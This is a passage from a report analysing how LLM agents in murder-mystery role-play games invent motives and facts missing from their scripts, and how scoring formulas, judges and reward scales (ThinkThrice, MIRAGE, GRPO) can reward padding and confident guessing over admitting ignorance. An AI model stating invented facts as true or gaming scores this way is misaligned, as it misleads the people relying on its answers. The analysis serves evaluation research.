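Designers disagree about whether this is a reason to forbid invention. Rahmati and Zhao argue for strict limits, because a single unplanned contradiction can break a puzzle based on contradictions. The case for more freedom is that players can ask about anything. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Uncover the Smoking Gun has you solve a murder mystery*, an article about another AI detective game, gives "What's your favourite Steely Dan song?" as a possible question for a suspect. Writers can't prepare for every such question, and a suspect who refused them all would be dull. Some of Rahmati and Zhao's players, those who most wanted to play the interrogator, preferred the version without the tree.

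One solution is to decide for each character whether invention is allowed. *Symbolically Scaffolded Play* (2025) describes a game in which a senior detective supplies the facts of the case and sticks to them, while two suspects improvise. Sarah is the culprit, and Mark, her lover, has falsely confessed. Players succeed by showing good investigative reasoning and don't have to find a single correct answer, so the suspects' believability matters more than their accuracy. Mark still needs a consistent false story, however, because players could learn nothing about why he confessed if his confession changed at random.

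The makers of *Hysteria in Howlsbend*, a game about finding a witch among three townsfolk, also changed what counts as success. Designer Charles Agriogianis says in Carnegie Mellon University's *Good Design Is the Magic Behind AI Game* that the team had limited control over the AI's dialogue and had to think carefully about how to define a successful experience.

*Uncover the Smoking Gun*, whose suspects are robots, makes some of the faults part of the story by presenting inconsistent testimony as "system overloads". Its producer, Gyu-sun Han, told Rock Paper Shotgun that this could add to the game's appeal, but he also called hallucination the project's greatest challenge and said it took a lot of time to deal with. A malfunction is a plausible reason for a robot to give a strange answer, but it doesn't help a player decide whether a particular answer is a clue.

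The game's physical evidence is a better defence. The A.V. Club's *Game Theory* found that players could get most of the information in each case from evidence and observation, so they relied less on what the robots told them.

Research on game characters has not settled how much freedom to give them. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (2026), a review of 42 papers, lists hallucination as an open problem in 26 of them, but only two describe safeguards that operate during play. One study in the review found that the best design depended on the type of player.

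The harm an invented answer does depends heavily on what other evidence the players have. If a robot in *Uncover the Smoking Gun* invents a debt, the player can check the claim against objects from the crime scene. In Jubensha, the players have only a few clue cards and one another's word, and they are entitled to assume that every civilian is telling the truth. If Boatman Wang invented the same debt, it could give an innocent man a motive for murder and make the civilians lose the vote.

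## How well do agents answer questions about a script they can read?

An agent playing Boatman Wang has Wang's whole script in its prompt throughout the game, so it should be able to answer any question whose answer is written there. Wu and colleagues tested this in December 2023 with GPT-3.5 agents in four Jubensha games. The agents got about 23 percent of the questions about their own scripts wrong. The study doesn't support treating that figure as the rate at which they made things up.

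### The ThinkThrice quiz

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the quiz, which has 720 factual questions. The prompts specified 20 questions about each character's life story and 20 about the character's timeline for the day of the murder. The models also had to answer each question and quote the line of script that contains the answer. One question is who employs Mate Zhang's brother, and the answer, Boss Yang, is in a line of Zhang's script.

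Every quiz question is designed to have an answer in somebody's script. The quiz therefore doesn't test how an agent responds when asked for a motive that the writers left out, where it must either invent a reason or admit that it has none.

Each agent answered questions about its own script and about the other players' scripts, which it had never seen. Wu and colleagues compared five versions of the agent, each with one more component or more attempts than the last. The scores are the proportion of correct answers.

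| Version of the agent | Own script | Other civilians' scripts | Murderer's script | All other scripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of the conversation | 0.770 | 0.300 | 0.321 | 0.305 |
| Memory retrieval | 0.759 | 0.409 | 0.380 | 0.402 |
| Memory and self-refinement | 0.757 | 0.467 | 0.487 | 0.471 |
| Memory, self-refinement and self-verification (one attempt) | 0.768 | 0.485 | 0.518 | 0.492 |
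| The same, with up to three attempts | 0.772 | 0.495 | 0.514 | 0.498 |

The additions helped agents learn about one another, raising their score on questions about other players' scripts from 0.305 to 0.498. Memory retrieval alone accounts for half of the gain. Their score on questions about their own scripts barely changed, with a gap of 0.015 between the highest and lowest values, or about 11 questions in 720.

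The quiz prompt helps explain why. It asks the model to answer a batch of questions as a clever observer of the game, not as Wang, and gives it a script and some remembered dialogue. Self-refinement and self-verification work on what agents say during the game, so they can affect the quiz only by improving the dialogue that agents remember. An agent that already has Wang's script has little to learn about Wang from better dialogue. The printed quiz prompt includes no check of answers against the script, so the flat column doesn't show that such a check is useless.

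The 77 percent score therefore measures how well agents read the script. It doesn't measure how truthfully an agent describes itself when another player questions it, since an agent playing the murderer has no reason to lie on the quiz.

### What the 23 percent contains

GPT-3.5 marked each factual answer correct or incorrect, depending on how close it was to the reference. An agent would get the same mark for leaving out half the answer, copying the wrong time or inventing an event. Wu and colleagues had two people check a sample of 200 answers and found that their marks agreed well with the model's. Wu and colleagues didn't sort the wrong answers by cause, so the results don't show how many of the 23 percent were inventions.

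The figure isn't even an upper limit, because an answer can be close to the reference and still include something made up. The answer that wrongly attributed Boss Yang's old addiction to Mate Zhang also included the true point that Zhang could supply plenty of drugs. The marker rejected this answer, but the reference was about Zhang's contacts with a gang of traffickers and mentioned neither point. If the reference had been about Zhang's supply of drugs, the marker might have accepted the answer despite the false claim about addiction.

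In the same batch of answers, the agent said that Zhang hid Boatman Wang's existence from Boss Yang because he feared that Wang would replace him as Yang's right-hand man. The agent had Wen's script, not Zhang's. Wu and colleagues publish no reference answer or mark for this response. A mark would show whether the reason was right, but not whether the agent had heard it from another player, inferred it or guessed.

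Agents may well invent answers more often when asked about other scripts, where even the best agents got half the questions wrong. They often lacked the information, and the prompt did not suggest that they could say so. But the study doesn't count refusals, so this is a guess.

### Adding what an answer left out

Self-refinement is meant to make answers more complete. It has five steps:

1. The agent drafts an answer.
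2. The model splits the question into parts. The host's opening request, for instance, becomes a request for an introduction, one for an account of the victim and one for a timeline.
3. The model lists the events in the character's timeline for the day of the murder.
4. For each event, it decides whether the event helps to answer any part of the question and whether the draft already includes it, with the time.
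5. The model rewrites the draft to add whatever is missing.

Wu and colleagues print Secretary Wen's self-introduction before and after this process. The draft omits her 18:10 meeting with Dr. Ling, and the revision adds it along with events at 22:40 and 23:00.

The draft also contains Wen's false claim that she was at Boss Yang's side all day, and gives her reason as "to prevent Boatman Wang from showing up". Nothing in the printed part of her script resembles this motive, and Yang hasn't even told her about the voyage. The agent appears to have invented a motive for its own character, to explain something she didn't do.

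Self-refinement only adds to the speech, so the revision keeps the claim and the motive. The revision also makes the speech less consistent, because Wen now sees Yang dead at about 22:20 and then notices him taking a bath at 22:40.

### Checking what is left

Self-verification is supposed to catch false statements by comparing the answer's claims about the day of the murder with the script. A claim with no specific time counts as incorrect. If the answer as a whole falls short of certain thresholds, the agent writes another one.

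The model listed five claims for Wen's revised speech, covering events from 18:10 to 23:00, but left out the sentence about staying at Yang's side. The invented motive was therefore never compared with the script and remained unchanged after self-refinement. This is only one printed example, but few others let a reader follow a motive for the agent's own character through every stage of checking.

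The modules may also make it harder for a murderer to lie. Wu and colleagues describe no exception for the murderer, so a false alibi would fail the check just as a mistake would, and self-refinement would add events that the murderer has reason to omit. The quiz scores fit this explanation. With memory alone, players scored slightly lower on questions about the murderer's script than on questions about the other civilians' scripts (0.380 against 0.409), but with self-refinement they scored slightly higher (0.487 against 0.467).

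An answer has to meet all three of these thresholds:

| Requirement | Question from the host | Question from another player |
|---|---|---|
| Proportion of claims that are correct | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Number of correct claims | 4 | 1 |
| Length | 350 words | 30 words |

The thresholds suit questions about where someone was on the day of the murder, but they suit questions about motive badly. If another player asks Wang why he joined the drug trade, "Zhang offered more money than I could turn down" is a complete and grounded answer. It fails because it is shorter than 30 words and contains no event from the day of the murder, so the agent has to try again.

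### How a less accurate answer can win

An agent may use up its attempts without meeting the thresholds. In that case it gives the answer with the highest score under this formula:

Score = A + (F + T + L/200)

A is the proportion of checked claims that are correct, F is the number of correct claims, T is the number of correct claims that include a specific time, and L is the length in words.

Suppose the host asks for an account of the day and the agent produces two answers, neither of which passes. The figures are constructed.

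| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked | 3 | 10 |
| Correct claims (F) | 3 | 6 |
| Correct claims with a time (T) | 3 | 6 |
| Accuracy (A) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Length (L) | 150 words | 400 words |
| Reason for failing | Too few facts, too short | Accuracy below 0.7 |
| Score | 1.0 + 3 + 3 + 0.75 = 7.75 | 0.6 + 6 + 6 + 2 = 14.6 |

The agent gives the long answer, which contains four false claims, and discards the answer that is entirely true. Accuracy adds at most one point to the score, while one more correct claim with a time adds two, and 200 words on any subject add one. The long answer would still score higher, by 8.4 to 6.75, if accuracy multiplied the bracket instead of being added to it.

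An invented motive can raise the score without risking accuracy. Suppose the agent playing Wang added 200 words to its short answer, describing his son's debts before the voyage. The checker ignores everything outside the day of the murder, so accuracy would stay at 1.0 and the score would rise to 8.75. Padding can also get an answer over the threshold. An accurate answer with four correct claims in 250 words fails only because it is too short, and 100 more words of invented family history would make it pass.

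These are weaknesses in the design, and Wu and colleagues don't report how often they affected a game. Overall, the modules seem to have helped. The annotator who rated the agents' self-introductions gave the full version the highest marks for fidelity to the script, naturalness and completeness, and civilians won most often with it.

### Correct answers with poor reasons

The second part of the quiz has 56 questions that require inference, which Wu and colleagues wrote by hand. They report two scores. Overall accuracy is the proportion of questions where the agent chooses the right answer. Informed accuracy counts a correct answer only if the agent can also give a sound rationale, so a lucky guess should not earn credit.

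To test the rationale, the researchers gave the agent the correct answer as if it were the agent's own previous reply, and asked for the reasoning behind it. They didn't tell the agent that the answer was correct. GPT-4 then compared the agent's reasoning with a reference rationale and marked it from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues checked these marks against human judgement, they counted 4 and 5 as good.

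An agent in this position resembles a player asked "Why did you quarrel with the victim?" The question supplies the conclusion, and the agent has to find reasons that fit. Those reasons may not describe how the agent would have reached the answer by itself.

The right answer to the question about the thumping sound in the ventilation duct is Secretary Wen, who was in the duct at the time. Wu and colleagues print four rationales from agents with different amounts of information, and label each premise and conclusion.

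| Information available | Main points in the rationale | Label for the conclusion | GPT-4's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory of the conversation | A missing cabinet key, a meeting at 18:10, Wen's job with Yang | Tenuous | 3 |
| Memory retrieval | The sound at 23:00, a letter Wen may have altered, a possible motive | Tenuous | 4 |
| Memory and both modules | The sound at 23:00, Wen's own mention of waiting in the duct | Plausible | 5 |
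| All players' scripts | Wen's return through the duct at 23:00 | Solid | 5 |

The first agent had almost nothing to connect Wen with the duct, so it collected facts about her. For example, she had asked Dr. Ling for information nearly five hours before the sound. Wu and colleagues label this premise irrelevant.

The agent with memory retrieval went further and speculated about another character's motive. It suggested that Wen might have tampered with a letter so that it revealed dealings between Dr. Ling and Mate Zhang, possibly to make Boss Yang suspicious of Ling. It concluded that Wen might therefore have had a motive to be involved in Yang's death. This inference is unsupported, because wanting Yang to distrust Ling is not a reason to kill Yang. Even a motive for murder would not show who was in the duct at 23:00.

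Wen does have a motive, because she wants to take over Yang's business. The agent reached a true conclusion from evidence that doesn't establish it, so an evaluator who checked only the conclusion against Wen's script would find no error.

GPT-4 gave this rationale a 4, which on the marking scale means mostly correct reasoning with only minor errors. But Wu and colleagues' labels for the same text include a flawed premise, two irrelevant steps and a tenuous conclusion. Informed accuracy tests the right thing, but in this example GPT-4 accepted a speculative motive as part of a good explanation. It also gave the same top mark to the plausible rationale and the solid one.

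Across the 56 questions, agents did better with more information, and did best with GPT-4 and all the scripts. Using GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 to answer from the same information could double or nearly triple both scores, though GPT-3.5 still played the games. Reasoning scores that depend this much on the model are out of date by now, as is the 77 percent figure.

### What MIRAGE's compliance score measures

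Cai and colleagues tried to measure an agent's fidelity to its script with a single number, the Script Compliance Index. It is the average of two scores, both assigned with the help of GPT-4-Turbo.

For the first part, the judge reads the character's material, the whole conversation and the solution to the mystery, then scores the agent's role-playing out of 20. For the second, the judge tries to reconstruct the character's script from only the conversation and the agent's actions. Software then compares the reconstruction with the real script using ROUGE-L, a measure based on the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them.

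The five models in the main experiment scored between 48.13 and 51.29 on average. Each score combines a role-playing mark and an overlap figure that differ greatly in size, so a score near 50 does not mean that a model followed half of its script. In *The Eastern Star Cruise Ship*, GPT-4 played Manager Xiu and received 19 out of 20 for role-playing, or 95 percent. Its compliance score was 55.50, which implies an overlap of only 16 percent. With the same overlap, a perfect role-playing mark would have produced a score of 58. In the same game, GPT-3.5 received 14 out of 20 as Singer Lin, but its implied overlap was higher, at about 18.5 percent.

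Low overlap has many causes unrelated to invention. A culprit who keeps a secret well gives the judge less to reconstruct. Much of a long script may never come up in conversation, and the judge will word even correct facts differently from the original writer. An invented debt might appear in the reconstruction, but only as a few words among thousands.

A judge could in principle lower the role-playing mark when an agent makes something up. But the judge is told to assess the player's ability in general, not to list claims that the script doesn't support, so a judge could easily mistake a vivid invented motive for good acting.

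The choice of judge also affects the index more than the choice of player does. GPT-3.5 scored 49.10 with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge and 38.46 with GPT-4o, a difference more than three times the gap between the best and worst players. As judge, GPT-4 ranked GPT-3.5 above both GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Cai and colleagues compared the automatic rankings with human rankings for one game, *Night at the Museum*. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. For the compliance score, tau ranged from 0.333 to 0.600, depending on which model was playing. The game has six characters, which make 15 pairs, so without ties a tau of 0.333 means that the two rankings agreed on ten pairs and disagreed on five.

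An agent in a long MIRAGE game may not be reading its full script, because a model summarises any text that is too long for the agent's model to accept. The summarising model is instructed to keep motives, times, places and goals, but Cai and colleagues acknowledge that summaries can affect an agent's decisions. If a summary dropped the reason for a quarrel, the agent would have to answer without it, and an evaluator who looked only at the original script would wrongly conclude that the agent had ignored the reason.

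### What WellPlay adds

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Questioning the Unknown*, introduced a much larger set of inferential questions. Their dataset, WellPlay, has 1,482 multiple-choice questions about 12 murder mysteries with 68 playable characters and 21 victims. Four paid annotators read all the scripts and wrote the questions, which fall into three groups:

- 117 questions about objectives, such as who killed the victim or who stole a wallet
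- 800 questions about reasoning, covering the method, motive, place and time of each crime, the killer's relationship to the victim, and the most likely suspects
- 565 questions about relationships between characters

WellPlay tests motives explicitly but narrowly. One item asks why the killer murdered a man named Hans Li Morette and offers love, vendetta, interest (meaning gain) and accident as answers. Every player except the killer is therefore answering about another character's motive. The options are also too broad to reveal much invention, since an agent could correctly choose "vendetta" because of a feud that appears in nobody's script.

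The prompt requires the agent to choose an option, so it can't reply that it doesn't know. The agent must also give its reasoning, but the accuracy score depends only on the choice. An evaluator looking for invented motives would have to read the reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues used the dataset to test Questum, their own system for playing these games, against ThinkThrice and two other systems, all with GPT-3.5. They also tested agents that didn't play and instead answered from either their own script or all the scripts.

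| Source of information | Objectives | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Own script only | 0.120 | 0.336 |
| Game played with ThinkThrice | 0.162 | 0.384 |
| Game played with Questum | 0.288 | 0.423 |
| All players' scripts | 0.370 | 0.508 |

Even with every script available, the model answered only about half of the reasoning questions correctly. Random guessing would get about a quarter of the four-option questions right. Missing testimony can't explain the model's errors, because it had access to everything the writers had given the players.

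Zhu and colleagues cut the scripts into segments of at most 50 tokens and retrieved the relevant ones, up to 4,000 tokens during play and 5,000 during the quiz, rather than putting the whole text in the prompt. In two of the games, the average script for one character is about 9,000 tokens, so an agent couldn't see all of its own script at once. A reason could also end up in a different segment from the act it explained. Some errors may therefore come from the search and others from poor reasoning, and the scores don't separate them.

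During the game, Questum also repeatedly asks each agent whether a given character has a motive for the crime. The agent must answer yes or no, with no option for insufficient evidence, and explain its answer in a sentence or two. The software uses a summary of these answers to choose the next questions and narrow the list of suspects, so a motive that an agent supplied on weak evidence could influence the rest of its investigation. Zhu and colleagues found that the method improved the final answers, but they did not measure whether the intermediate explanations were supported by evidence.

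Four people also played three of the games with agents and rated them. Questum scored 3.50 out of 5 for response quality, while the other systems scored between 2.83 and 3.00. This rating was meant to reflect whether answers were accurate and fit the character's background, but the players had no more information than the agents did and couldn't look up another character's script.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with dialogues, including four versions of Inspector Howard questioning Farmer Jack about the murder of Merchant Green. In the ThinkThrice version, Jack says he heard some sounds but couldn't see who was there. In the Questum version, Howard first states that Jack saw someone leave the house, then asks what the person was wearing. Jack recalls dark clothes, hurried footsteps and a path towards the mountain. Zhu and colleagues praise this answer for giving players key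 clues to investigate. They compare the four answers for detail, relevance and emotion, but don't check them against Jack's script. If the script includes these details, this is the best of the four answers, but if it doesn't, the mountain path is a false lead, like Adrian Gale's depot.

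## Why do agents fill gaps in a script instead of saying they do not know?

If Farmer Jack's script doesn't describe the person who left the house, the agent playing him should tell Inspector Howard that he doesn't know what the person was wearing. Researchers have proposed several reasons a model might give a detailed answer instead. Developers may have trained it to guess, the question may imply that an answer exists, the prompt may require detail, or the model may use plots and facts it learned in training.

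Most of the evidence comes from ordinary question answering, where the model plays no character. Role-play experiments mainly examine the effects of false assumptions in questions and of knowledge from training. Their counts of unsupported claims include every kind, not just invented motives.

### Tests that reward guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because developers train and test them in ways that reward it. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise similar model that admits uncertainty.

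A penalty for wrong answers can reverse this. Kalai and colleagues suggest instructing the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If p is the probability that a guess is right, its average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Threshold 50% (penalty 1) | Threshold 75% (penalty 3) |
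|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | −0.60 | −2.20 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75 percent threshold, but its formula gives 3.)

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but an honest refusal may still score lower on its marking scale than a fair answer that contains invented details.

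Allowing a model to decline may not stop it from guessing. Researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a 2024 model, for Adam Kalai's birthday, but only if it knew the date. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The argument doesn't fully apply to role-play. If a script contains no motive, no guess can match it, so a quiz marked against the script would give zero for both an invented motive and "I don't know". Guessing still raises the agent's expected score if it can't tell which questions have answers, or if all of them do, as in the ThinkThrice quiz. Kalai and colleagues also exempt fiction from their view that models should not state confident falsehoods, and a model playing a suspect is in a sense writing fiction. Their evidence includes no role-play, so applying it to Boatman Wang is an extrapolation.

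Developers also train models on ratings of whole answers, often with no answer key. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a model trained on their ratings learns to sound confident. According to the paper, using another language model as the judge makes the problem worse. This argument also concerns ordinary questions, but it fits role-play better, because a rater who hasn't read the script can't tell a vivid invented motive from one in the script.

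### How often current models guess

Models now differ enormously in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual knowledge by a company that compares AI models, calculates a "hallucination rate" as follows:

incorrect answers / (incorrect + partial + unattempted answers)

The rate excludes correct answers. If a model got 60 of 100 questions right, a rate of 59 percent would mean it answered about 24 of the other 40 wrong.

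*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported a rate of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting and 55 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol. The lowest rates were 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 14 percent for Command A+. The rate can also change quickly within one company. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis removed easy questions from the test in October, so the September figures aren't directly comparable with the November ones.

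The test's main score penalises wrong answers but not refusals, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend, and this changes which model wins. Claude Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, 68 percent, but its main score was 46, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54. Artificial Analysis announced Carbon's first place on the test, among other results, in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

A leading model therefore need not guess often. The test involves no characters or scripts, so it does not show whether a model that declines obscure factual questions would also decline to explain Wang's quarrel.

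### Questions that assume a reason

Someone who asks an agent "Why did you hate him?" assumes both that the character hated the victim and that there was a reason. If the script describes the two as friends, the agent can correct the questioner. If the script mentions the hatred but not its cause, the question is reasonable, but the agent can't answer it from the script.

Training may make models less likely to correct people. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises research showing that human raters prefer responses that agree with them, so a model trained on their ratings could learn to accept a questioner's assumptions. This finding, too, comes from outside role-play.

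*Mitigating Hallucination in Fictional Character Role-Play* (Sadeq, Xie and colleagues, 2024) offers more direct evidence. Its dataset contains 72,000 interview questions for more than 2,000 characters from films and plays. A quarter are "adversarial", meaning they are designed to draw a character into talking about another story. One asks Anakin Skywalker of *Star Wars* how his friendship with Spock, from *Star Trek*, influenced his decisions during the Clone Wars. An ordinary role-playing agent, with a character description and relevant dialogue in its prompt, answered as if the two were friends.

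The researchers split each answer into separate claims and calculated the proportion that the story supported. All three models they tested did worse on the adversarial questions than on open-ended ones.

| Model | Open-ended questions | Adversarial questions |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 0.72 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.76 | 0.61 |

False assumptions probably explain part of the gap, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways. A cleaner experiment would ask the same question with and without the false assumption. The models are also old and mostly small. In Rahmati and Zhao's detective game, the suspect seldom accepted evidence the player had made up, so the problem may be much rarer when players aren't trying to provoke it.

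These tests don't cover questions about a quarrel that did happen but whose cause the script doesn't give. Anakin's friendship with Spock conflicts with what the model has learned about *Star Wars*, whereas an invented motive for Wang's quarrel might not conflict with anything. An agent could therefore reject every false assumption and still invent reasons for events that did happen.

### Demands for detail

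Prompts often require more information than a script contains. ThinkThrice's scoring formula directly rewards length. Zhong and colleagues' prompt for generating innocent characters' introductions requires a timed account of the character's actions before and during the day of the crime, along with everything relevant to the case. It also forbids adding anything beyond the character's background. An agent with a thin biography can meet both requirements only by giving a short answer.

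Interviewers may add to the pressure to fill gaps. In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained models to play nine historical and fictional figures, then had ChatGPT interview them. If a character dodged a question with a vague answer, the interviewer asked follow-up questions. The study doesn't compare answers before and after the follow-ups, so it can't show whether the characters invented more when pressed. Researchers could test this by giving an agent the same script and question with and without a demand for detail, and counting the unsupported claims.

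Staying in character makes ignorance harder to express. People usually know why they quarrelled with someone, so "I don't know" sounds evasive from a suspect even when the script supports no other answer. The evidence for this is indirect. When Sadeq and colleagues removed the character description from their own system's prompt, the share of supported claims on adversarial questions fell from 0.72 to 0.64. The description evidently helped more than it harmed, but it also contains facts about the character, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of staying in character.

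Training examples can also encourage a model to invent. Shao and colleagues created memories for their characters by giving GPT-3.5 passages from Wikipedia and asking it to list scenes that probably happened, then to expand each scene with dialogue and the character's private thoughts. Most of that detail has no source. When the researchers asked the model they had trained to play Beethoven about his parents, it said that his mother had helped him during his early years in Vienna, where she worked as a seamstress. Beethoven's mother died in Bonn in 1787, five years before he moved to Vienna. The error concerns an event in his life, not a motive. Shao and colleagues discuss the reply as an example of a more human answer because it also describes Beethoven's harsh father with feeling.

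### Familiar plots and famous characters

In a murder mystery, almost everyone has a reason to hate the victim. The prompt that Zhong and colleagues use to write character scripts requires a plausible motive for every character, although only one is the murderer. In *College Murder*, one of these mysteries, the victim is Professor Finch, who has blackmailed one student, failed another, stolen a colleague's grant proposal, threatened to report a janitor for theft and exploited his teaching assistant.

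A model trained on many such stories will assign a high probability to a grudge after "I hated him because". Kalai and colleagues' account of birthdays suggests how this could lead a model to invent a motive. A model can learn what a birthday looks like without learning which date belongs to whom, and it cannot work out a person's birthday from other facts. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this first stage of training. Similarly, a model can learn what a motive for murder looks like and have no information about Wang's. The analogy is imperfect because a real person has a birthday even if the model has never seen it, whereas an unwritten motive may not exist.

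Knowledge from training can make a model's role-play either less accurate or more accurate. Sadeq and colleagues describe Hiccup, from *How to Train Your Dragon*, claiming to have learned a fire-making spell at Hogwarts, the school in *Harry Potter*. But for a famous character, training also fills many gaps correctly. When the researchers replaced names in the prompts so that the model couldn't easily recognise the story, the proportion of supported claims fell from 0.72 to 0.56.

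Answers were less accurate for less popular characters. An original character such as Boatman Wang is an extreme case. The lower accuracy fits with models substituting familiar plots for missing facts, but it doesn't prove that they do, because minor characters also have fewer lines for the software to retrieve.

### Training a character to be ignorant

Shao and colleagues tried to train models to show ignorance when their characters would not know the answer. For each character, they generated fewer than 100 "protective scenes" in which someone persistently asks about things the character could not know, and the character responds with confusion. They added these to an average of about 1,600 ordinary scenes and trained a separate copy of LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023, for each character.

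The evidence that the protective scenes worked is one printed comparison. When asked how to write a sorting program in Python, the Beethoven agent trained without the scenes answered, while the one trained with them said that he didn't understand and asked for an explanation. The study reports no scores across a larger set of questions.

Even if the method works as well as this example suggests, it addresses a different problem. LLaMA had learned about Python in training, and the scenes taught it to withhold that knowledge. An agent asked for a motive that its script doesn't include has no such knowledge to withhold. Scenes that train agents to admit these gaps would need characters who are asked about their own pasts and say that they can't explain some part of them.

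### Keeping only the claims a model is sure of

RoleFact, the system that Sadeq and colleagues developed, removes doubtful claims after the model has drafted an answer:

1. The software retrieves relevant passages from the story.
2. The model drafts an answer in character.
3. The model splits the draft into separate claims.
4. It checks each claim against the retrieved passages and keeps those they support.
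5. For each remaining claim, the model judges m times, from its own knowledge, whether the story supports it. If it answers yes k times, the claim stays only when k/m is at least a threshold t.
6. The model rewrites the answer without the rejected claims. If the question contained a false assumption, it may correct that too.

The researchers chose a threshold of 0.6. If the model checked a claim five times, three positive judgements would be enough to keep it.

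On adversarial questions, the proportion of supported claims in GPT-3.5's answers rose from 0.61 to 0.72. The answers remained nearly as informative, averaging 3.7 supported claims instead of 3.8. These averages suggest that unsupported claims fell from about 2.4 per answer to about 1.4. That is a useful reduction, but more than a quarter of the claims still lacked support.

The fifth step is useful for *Star Wars* because the model knows the films, but it is the weak point for an original mystery. Suppose Wang says that he quarrelled with Zhang over his son's debts. No passage supports this, so the model turns to its own knowledge of the story, but it has none. If it approves the claim because it sounds plausible, the debts stay in the answer. It would be safer to omit the step for an original mystery and keep only what the script supports.

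### Training on generated mysteries

Zhong and colleagues trained two small models, with about 3 and 7 billion parameters, partly on 34 murder mysteries written by other models. The models first learned to imitate sample dialogues and answers. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, in which each model produced several responses and training made the higher-scoring ones more likely. DeepSeek-V3 scored the responses for role-play.

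The judge does see the character's background, so the reward takes account of fidelity to the script. For an innocent character answering another player, the marking scale is roughly:

- 10 for an answer that is truthful, direct and helpful
- 8 or 9 for a truthful answer that is slightly evasive
- 5 to 7 for a lie or fabrication
- 1 to 4 for an answer that is non-responsive or nonsensical

The scale penalises fabrication but ranks it above failing to respond, and it has no entry for an honest "I don't know". The judge could reasonably mark that reply as either slightly evasive or non-responsive. The choice has a large effect because the training method, GRPO, compares responses to the same prompt by subtracting the group's average mark from each mark and dividing the result by the standard deviation. Training then makes responses with positive values more likely and those with negative values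 less likely.

The marks in this example are made up. In one case, the judge treats "I don't know" as non-responsive and gives it a 2, and in the other, the judge treats it as slightly evasive and gives it an 8.

| Reply to "Why did you quarrel?" | Mark | Result if "I don't know" gets 2 | Result if "I don't know" gets 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vivid invented motive | 7 | +1.07 | +0.45 |
| Ordinary invented motive | 6 | +0.53 | −0.45 |
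| Clumsy invented motive | 5 | 0 | −1.34 |
| "I don't know" | 2 or 8 | −1.60 | +1.34 |

In the first case, training would teach the model to invent motives and stop admitting ignorance, even though the judge had recognised every invention. A simple fix would be to state in the marking scale that "I don't know" deserves a high mark when the background contains no answer.

The practice questions also gave the models no clear opportunity to learn that a script may not contain the answer. Zhong and colleagues generated 1,060 multiple-choice questions about the scripts, some of them about motives, and each has one correct answer among four options. The printed instructions don't ask for questions whose answer is missing from the script.

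The results don't show whether the models invented less. The role-play score measures how coherent and natural the dialogue is, out of 10. Training raised it from 4.69 to 6.35 for the smaller model and lowered it from 7.11 to 6.82 for the larger one. Another score, out of 100, compares a written explanation of the murderer's actions and motives, not the agent's own, with a reference answer. It rose from 23.93 to 34.25 for the smaller model. Imitation alone had reduced it to 17.02, so reinforcement learning was responsible for the improvement. A low score could reflect either an invented motive or an incomplete explanation.

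### The cost of "I don't know"

An agent that never invents anything is easy to build, even though *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites a proof that every language model must hallucinate on some input. Kalai and colleagues respond that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and say "I don't know" to everything else. A suspect built this way would be tedious to question because it could answer only the questions on its list.

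Sadeq and colleagues measured part of this loss by testing a stricter system that kept only claims supported by the retrieved passages. On adversarial questions, the number of supported claims in GPT-3.5's answers fell from 3.8 to 2.8. Human raters' scores on a seven-point scale fell from 5.8 to 5.2 for informativeness and from 5.2 to 4.3 for speaking style. RoleFact scored 5.7 and 5.3, so most of the loss came from the strict rule rather than from checking claims. However, RoleFact had the advantage of working with well-known stories, and a model would have less to draw on in an original mystery.

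Frequent refusals would also help the murderer in a Jubensha game, who could evade questions without standing out if everyone freely answered "I don't know." Writers can avoid some of these refusals by supplying answers in advance, as Rahmati and Zhao's knowledge tree does for alibis.

Using a single threshold for all questions is probably a mistake. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties would ideally reflect the harm an error does, but consider this impractical for general tests because the harm depends on the task and the user. A game's designers know much more about the harm an error would do in their game. They could let Wang make up who taught him to cook but require firm support for any reason he gives for a quarrel with the victim.

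An agent can say it doesn't know something and then share what it does know. RoleFact's Anakin denies knowing Spock, then explains that his training with Obi-Wan and other Jedi shaped his decisions in the war. Wang could say that he can't explain the quarrel, then describe when it happened and who was there.

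## What happens when a hidden role or choice was never written down?

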